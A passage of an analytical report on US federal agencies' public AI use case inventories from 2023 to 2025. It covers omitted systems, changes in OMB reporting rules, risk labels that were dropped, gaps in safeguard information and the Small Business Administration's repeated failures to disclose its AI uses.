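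This is a reasonable explanation, but the study did not measure staffing at each agency or test whether better-staffed agencies complied more often. The researchers inferred the shortage from the poor results and from earlier scholarship. They also suggest that officials may not have expected the order to last, because President Trump signed it after losing the 2020 election, and that agencies may have had different incentives. The oceanic administration, for instance, may have disclosed so many uses to help justify more AI funding.

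A lack of staff seems a poor explanation for CBP's omission in particular. The agency wrote six privacy impact assessments, so it had enough staff to add an entry to the inventory. More likely, the people who compiled the inventory did not consult the people who wrote the assessments, or somebody decided to leave the system out.

Finally, the order had no penalty for agencies that ignored it, and outsiders had no good way to challenge an omission. John Davisson, an attorney at EPIC, told FedScoop that the public can't challenge these withholdings as easily as it can under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. Embarrassment did sometimes prompt agencies to act. The National Archives announced that it would post its inventory only after FedScoop asked about the requirement, and several agencies published theirs after the Stanford white paper. The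 white paper may not have been the only cause, since Congress wrote the inventory into law the month the paper came out and the CIO Council issued new guidance in January 2023.

Publicity can also encourage agencies to do the minimum. Lawrence and colleagues warned that agencies might treat the requirements as checklists instead of using them to plan. Lynne Parker, who worked on the 2020 order, has also raised the problem of box-checking. An agency that only wants to avoid criticism can post a short list or a statement that it has no AI, as HUD and the Small Business Administration did, and outsiders will count it as compliant.

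### Congress, advocates and the White House respond

Hysen testified on September 14, 2023 before the House subcommittee that oversees government technology. Its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, cited the Stanford findings about missing inventories and the omitted facial recognition program at Homeland Security. She asked Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, what her office was doing to improve the inventories. Prabhakar said the inventory was "very much work in progress" and that her office was working with agencies. Representative Nick Langworthy asked her to pledge to keep working for consistent, complete and accurate inventories. She agreed that they mattered and promised further progress, but gave no deadline.

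Hysen could have explained why Homeland Security's inventory lacked facial recognition, but nobody asked him. The subcommittee members asked more about crime, cyberattacks and jobs.

The next day, in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), the subcommittee accused the Biden administration of being "delinquent in complying with laws and regulations" on federal AI. The charge covered more than the inventories. Mace's main complaint was that Congress had required guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and OMB was more than two years late with it. That delay was real but was a separate failure from the missing inventories.

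Civil rights and privacy groups wanted the inventories to include more information as well as more uses. In August 2023, a group of civil rights organizations asked the White House to require details showing whether each use followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles from October 2022. They also wanted every agency to report annually on its progress. Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told FedScoop that the lists should explain how agencies had tested a system and why they had chosen it. Other experts asked for the names of vendors and contractors. Anna Blue of the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute suggested giving the public a way to request more information about an entry.

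Most of these requests would not have exposed an omitted system, since vendor and testing fields only help readers when the system already has an entry. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, addressed the omissions more directly when she questioned how agencies decided what to include. In December 2023, CDT's *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023) urged OMB to quickly issue more detailed inventory instructions.

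The White House responded that agencies were ultimately responsible for the accuracy of their own inventories and that the guidance was improving. In August 2023, OMB acknowledged "issues with reporting" and said its staff and the CIO Council were helping agencies resolve them. Stosz said conversations with agencies had already led to better guidance for 2023. He hoped the new chief AI officers required by Biden's October 2023 order would give each agency somebody clearly accountable for its list. In April 2024, Drew Myklegard, the deputy federal chief information officer, said, "We're not going to get it right the first time," according to FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories*.

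This is a fair defense of the early confusion about definitions and sub-agencies, which clearer instructions could reduce. It is less persuasive about omissions such as CBP's, since CBP had already described its system in detail. Making agencies responsible for accuracy also works only if somebody checks their lists. OMB or the CIO Council could have compared the inventories with the agencies' published privacy assessments, as the Stanford researchers did for a few systems.

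## Did the inventories of 2024 and 2025 close the gaps?

The later inventories fixed most of the format problems and covered far more agencies. Some of the best-known omissions of 2023 now have entries. Agencies published much more about individual systems in 2024, but some of that detail was gone by 2025. The public still can't tell how many uses agencies withhold.

### The 2024 rules

Under OMB's August 2024 guidance, agencies had to complete the same online form for every AI use by December 16, 2024. They then had to post the releasable entries on their websites as a CSV file. The form had fixed options for each use's stage of development.

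OMB also settled several questions that had confused officials. A use counted as planned once an agency had allocated funds or resources to it or approved a formal plan. Software that only follows rules written by people didn't count as AI, but agencies couldn't exclude a system for being simple. Research stayed exempt unless it already influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operation. Agencies in doubt had to "err on the side of inclusion", and an agency without AI still had to post a notice.

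For the first time, agencies also had to label each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. OMB's March 2024 memorandum listed purposes that counted as rights- or safety-impacting unless an agency's chief AI officer determined otherwise. Uses in either category needed safeguards, such as an impact assessment, real-world testing and monitoring. From December 1, 2024, agencies had to stop any such use that lacked them, unless it had an extension or a waiver. The inventory form included separate questions about these safeguards.

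The 2024 rules on withholding uses were much stricter than before. An agency could keep a use out of its public inventory only if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, and it had to justify the omission. Avoiding embarrassment was not a valid reason. If only some details were sensitive, the agency had to publish the rest. Agencies also had to publish aggregate metrics on the uses they withheld, as did the Defense Department, which was still exempt from listing its uses individually. These metrics should have given the public at least a rough idea of how much was missing. But when the first 2024 file came out, there was no clear date for publishing them, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*.

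### The 2025 rules

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but his administration kept the inventories. An OMB memorandum that April merged the two risk labels into one, "high-impact," for AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies can also mark a use as presumed high-impact but not actually so, but they must explain why.

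Critics think this test exempts too many uses. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that it was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out that AI often informs a person who then makes the decision. In such cases, it can be much harder to tell whether the AI was the principal basis for the decision than whether it played a part.

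Sources disagree about how new the "principal basis" test was. Brookings says the Trump administration used it to replace a broader standard, under which AI only had to "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Das and colleagues say the 2024 definitions already used "principal basis". Both could be right if the broader phrase came from the list of presumed purposes and the narrower one from the definitions themselves. In that case, the standard changed less than the critics suggest, and how agencies applied it matters more.

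The other major change was to how agencies report commercial products. OMB listed 20 common tasks, such as summarizing a long report, drafting documents or generating code, and each agency now reports once whether it uses AI for them. Only high-impact uses of such products need their own entry. This partly answers the FAA's ChatGPT question from 2023, since an agency whose staff write code with a chatbot must now report it. But the report covers the whole agency, so readers would not learn that the staff worked on air traffic.

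In the 2025 list of commercial products, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. The share of agencies that reported summarizing long documents with AI rose from 39.0% to 86.7% in a year, although Das and colleagues think the simpler format accounts for some of the rise. Agencies did not have to describe the data or oversight involved. The most widespread AI in government now has the least detailed disclosure, although, as OMB argued, it would be impractical to list every office that uses Copilot.

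The rules on withheld uses became weaker. OMB still limits the acceptable reasons for withholding a use, but it no longer asks for the reason on the 2025 form or requires aggregate metrics. Agencies must publish a count only of the withheld uses for which they have waived a safeguard.

### Why the totals differ

The White House released the first 2024 file two days after the agencies' deadline. It contained 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, and 227 of those uses had a rights or safety label. The total later grew to 2,133, with 351 labelled uses. The additions were probably late submissions. Most seem to have arrived after mid-January 2025, because *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), written by the federal chief information officer at the time, still gave the total as just over 1,700. Labelled uses made up about a third of the net increase, compared with 13% of the first file, so the agencies that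 filed late may have included some with especially sensitive work.

The 2025 file has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a 105% rise from the first 2024 total, while Brookings gives a 69% rise from the later 2024 total. The lower figure is better because it doesn't count late reporting as growth. Even so, NASA's changed reporting accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Excluding NASA from both years, the rise is about 51%.

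Government Executive counts 56 submitting agencies for 2025, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The larger figure may include agencies that submitted only the list of commercial products or had no AI to report.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 710 | 1,757, later 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Columns | 10 | 62 | 36 |
| Development stage | Agencies' own words | Fixed options | Fixed options |
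| AI technique | Agencies' own words | Not requested | Fixed options |
| Supplier | Omitted | Contract number | Vendor name |
| Uses with a risk label | No label | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |
| Common commercial products | Exempt | A question in each entry | Separate list for each agency |
| Aggregate metrics on withheld uses | Not required | Required | Not required |

These totals are still not counts of working systems. About 9% of the 2025 entries were retired uses, and nearly 60% of the entries with deployment information were pilots or had not been deployed.

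### Wider coverage

The number of agencies with entries almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 21 to 41 by Brookings' count. No small agencies took part in 2023, but 11 did in 2025, reporting 60 uses in total. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025. Some of them may have only recently started using AI, so their absence from earlier inventories doesn't prove that they had broken the rules.

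Homeland Security's inventory now includes the kinds of facial recognition missing from its 2022 list. The 2025 file has entries for Customs and Border Protection's facial matching at airline check-in and for a Transportation Security Administration program that identifies PreCheck travelers without physical documents or contact. The department did not classify the check-in system as high-impact, saying it is "an option for travelers, not a requirement".

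The inventories also have a new gap. According to Brookings, they don't account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, has tried to deploy across agencies.

### Following a use from one year to the next

Das and colleagues tried to trace what became of each system across the three consolidated files and found it very difficult. They first linked entries with matching titles, then scored the remaining pairs by how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were. One of them reviewed the most promising pairs by hand.

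Only 254 entries from 2023, or 36% of that year's file, could be matched to entries in the 2024 file. Between 2024 and 2025, 1,332 entries could be matched, and 150 uses could be followed through all three years. The uses in the other 456 entries from 2023 had not necessarily ended, because the 2024 rules required agencies to keep retired uses in the list and mark them as retired. So agencies must have renamed, merged or moved many of these entries, judged that they no longer qualified, or dropped them against instructions, but the files don't show which.

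Permanent identifiers would have solved much of this problem, but the 2024 file has none and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one. Agencies with identifiers in both 2023 and 2025 used different formats in the two years, so the researchers could not match any entries by identifier. OMB is partly responsible because its 2024 and 2025 guidance required an identifier on the internal form but let agencies delete the column before publication.

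### Uses that lost their risk label

Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that had a rights or safety label in 2024 to entries in the 2025 inventory. Of these, 228 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 44 (16%) were not. Brookings used a simpler method, matching entries by agency and name, and found fewer pairs. It counted 175 uses that kept the top label and 32 (15%) that lost it. The rates are nearly the same, so the result probably doesn't depend much on how the researchers matched entries.

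Agencies explained few of these changes. They moved 16 of the 44 uses to the presumed-but-not-high-impact category, which requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which does not require one, and gave no reason for 18 of those. The required justifications were often generic. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in the presumed category, and that sentence only repeated the definition. The department had labelled one of these uses, LexisNexis Accurint, rights-impacting the year before, and its description of the system's outputs had not changed.

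Similar systems also received different labels. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, has two Justice Department entries in the 2025 file. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. Das and colleagues cite reviews in which CDT found inconsistent and blank risk labels.

Some of the downgrades may have been sensible corrections, because OMB's list of presumed purposes could have led agencies to label too many uses in 2024. A few uses also gained the label. But an agency that removes the label from a use no longer has to report on the safeguards, so it should have to explain every removal.

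### Missing information about risks

In January 2025, Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the labelled uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way for people to appeal or opt out. A year later, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required risk information. These figures don't show that safeguards declined sharply, because a use with an impact assessment could still lack other required information.

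The VA accounts for much of the missing information, including 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact entries that had no answer about potential impacts. It had been more open in 2024, when it named the medical and demographic data involved in its Care Assessment Needs Score, including race, sex and age. In 2025 it left those answers blank. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA might still be taking the same care, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence". The Justice Department, by contrast, answered several questions that it had left blank in 2024.

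Part of the problem was timing, because agencies had to publish their inventories by January 28, 2026, but had until April 3 to put the safeguards in place. Das and colleagues report that after the April deadline, the VA completed its answers for most of its high-impact uses and moved the rest into categories that no longer required answers. The consolidated file doesn't show either change.

OMB also removed some useful questions. In 2024, it asked agencies whether a labelled system could act without direct human involvement, how they notified people about the AI, and what they had done about unequal performance across demographic groups. The 2025 form has none of these questions, though it does cover operator training and fail-safes. Agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of the high-impact entries where an answer was required. The 2025 file also replaced contract numbers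 with vendor names, which makes spending harder to trace.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, argue that the entries contain too little detail for anyone to judge a system. Most descriptions are about a sentence long. One of their examples is a VA tool, still in development, that would listen to calls to the veterans' crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide. They accept that an agency could run such a system responsibly, but a reader can't tell from the inventory whether the VA will.

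Their criticism is fair, and the rules make the problem worse for systems like this one. Agencies have to answer the risk questions, including the one about pre-deployment testing, only once a high-impact use is fully deployed. The public therefore learns least about a system while there is still time to object to it. Sanders and Schneier would prefer rules closer to Canada's, which require a published risk assessment for automated decisions about citizens.

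### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, shows how an agency could keep missing the requirements throughout these reforms. In 2021, it adopted a machine learning tool that assessed fraud risk in applications for pandemic loan forgiveness and could automatically clear low-risk ones. In May 2023, SBA's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Development and Improvements on Loan Program Modernization* (2023) announced that, starting that August, AI would help check every loan in its two main programs for fraud before approval. Those programs had provided $35 billion to 57,000 businesses the previous year.

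Yet the SBA's inventory listed no AI uses. Senator Joni Ernst pointed out the contradiction in a May 2024 letter, according to FedScoop's *Ernst seeks information about SBA’s artificial intelligence use cases, IT work*. Officials nevertheless told GAO auditors that the agency had "never had any AI use cases", MeriTalk reported, citing GAO's March 2025 review of the pandemic loan programs.

In GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026), SBA officials explained that for 2021 through 2023 they had looked for AI only within the chief information officer's office. This supports the earlier suspicion that some inventories were incomplete because nobody had asked the right people. In 2024 the SBA asked the whole agency and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December but never did. Officials could not explain why, because the staff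 responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

The SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 and posted its first public inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks after the deadline. The inventory listed seven uses with operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that these were early experiments with no end users, so even the new list was misleading. GAO recommended written procedures for compiling the inventory, and the SBA agreed.

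The new inventory also omitted an SBA pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot in January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company. In September, the SBA's inspector general reported the omission and said the pilot should count as high-impact (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). SBA managers disagreed with that label, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

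The SBA published its 2025 inventory two months after signing the contract and could easily have added the pilot. OMB's rules partly excuse the omission, since agencies had to submit their inventories in December, before the contract, and were only encouraged to keep the public versions current. In July the SBA announced a wider deployment of the software, which SBA (2026) described as using AI to find leads and support criminal enforcement. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting AI uses from every office and a better way to identify the high-impact ones.
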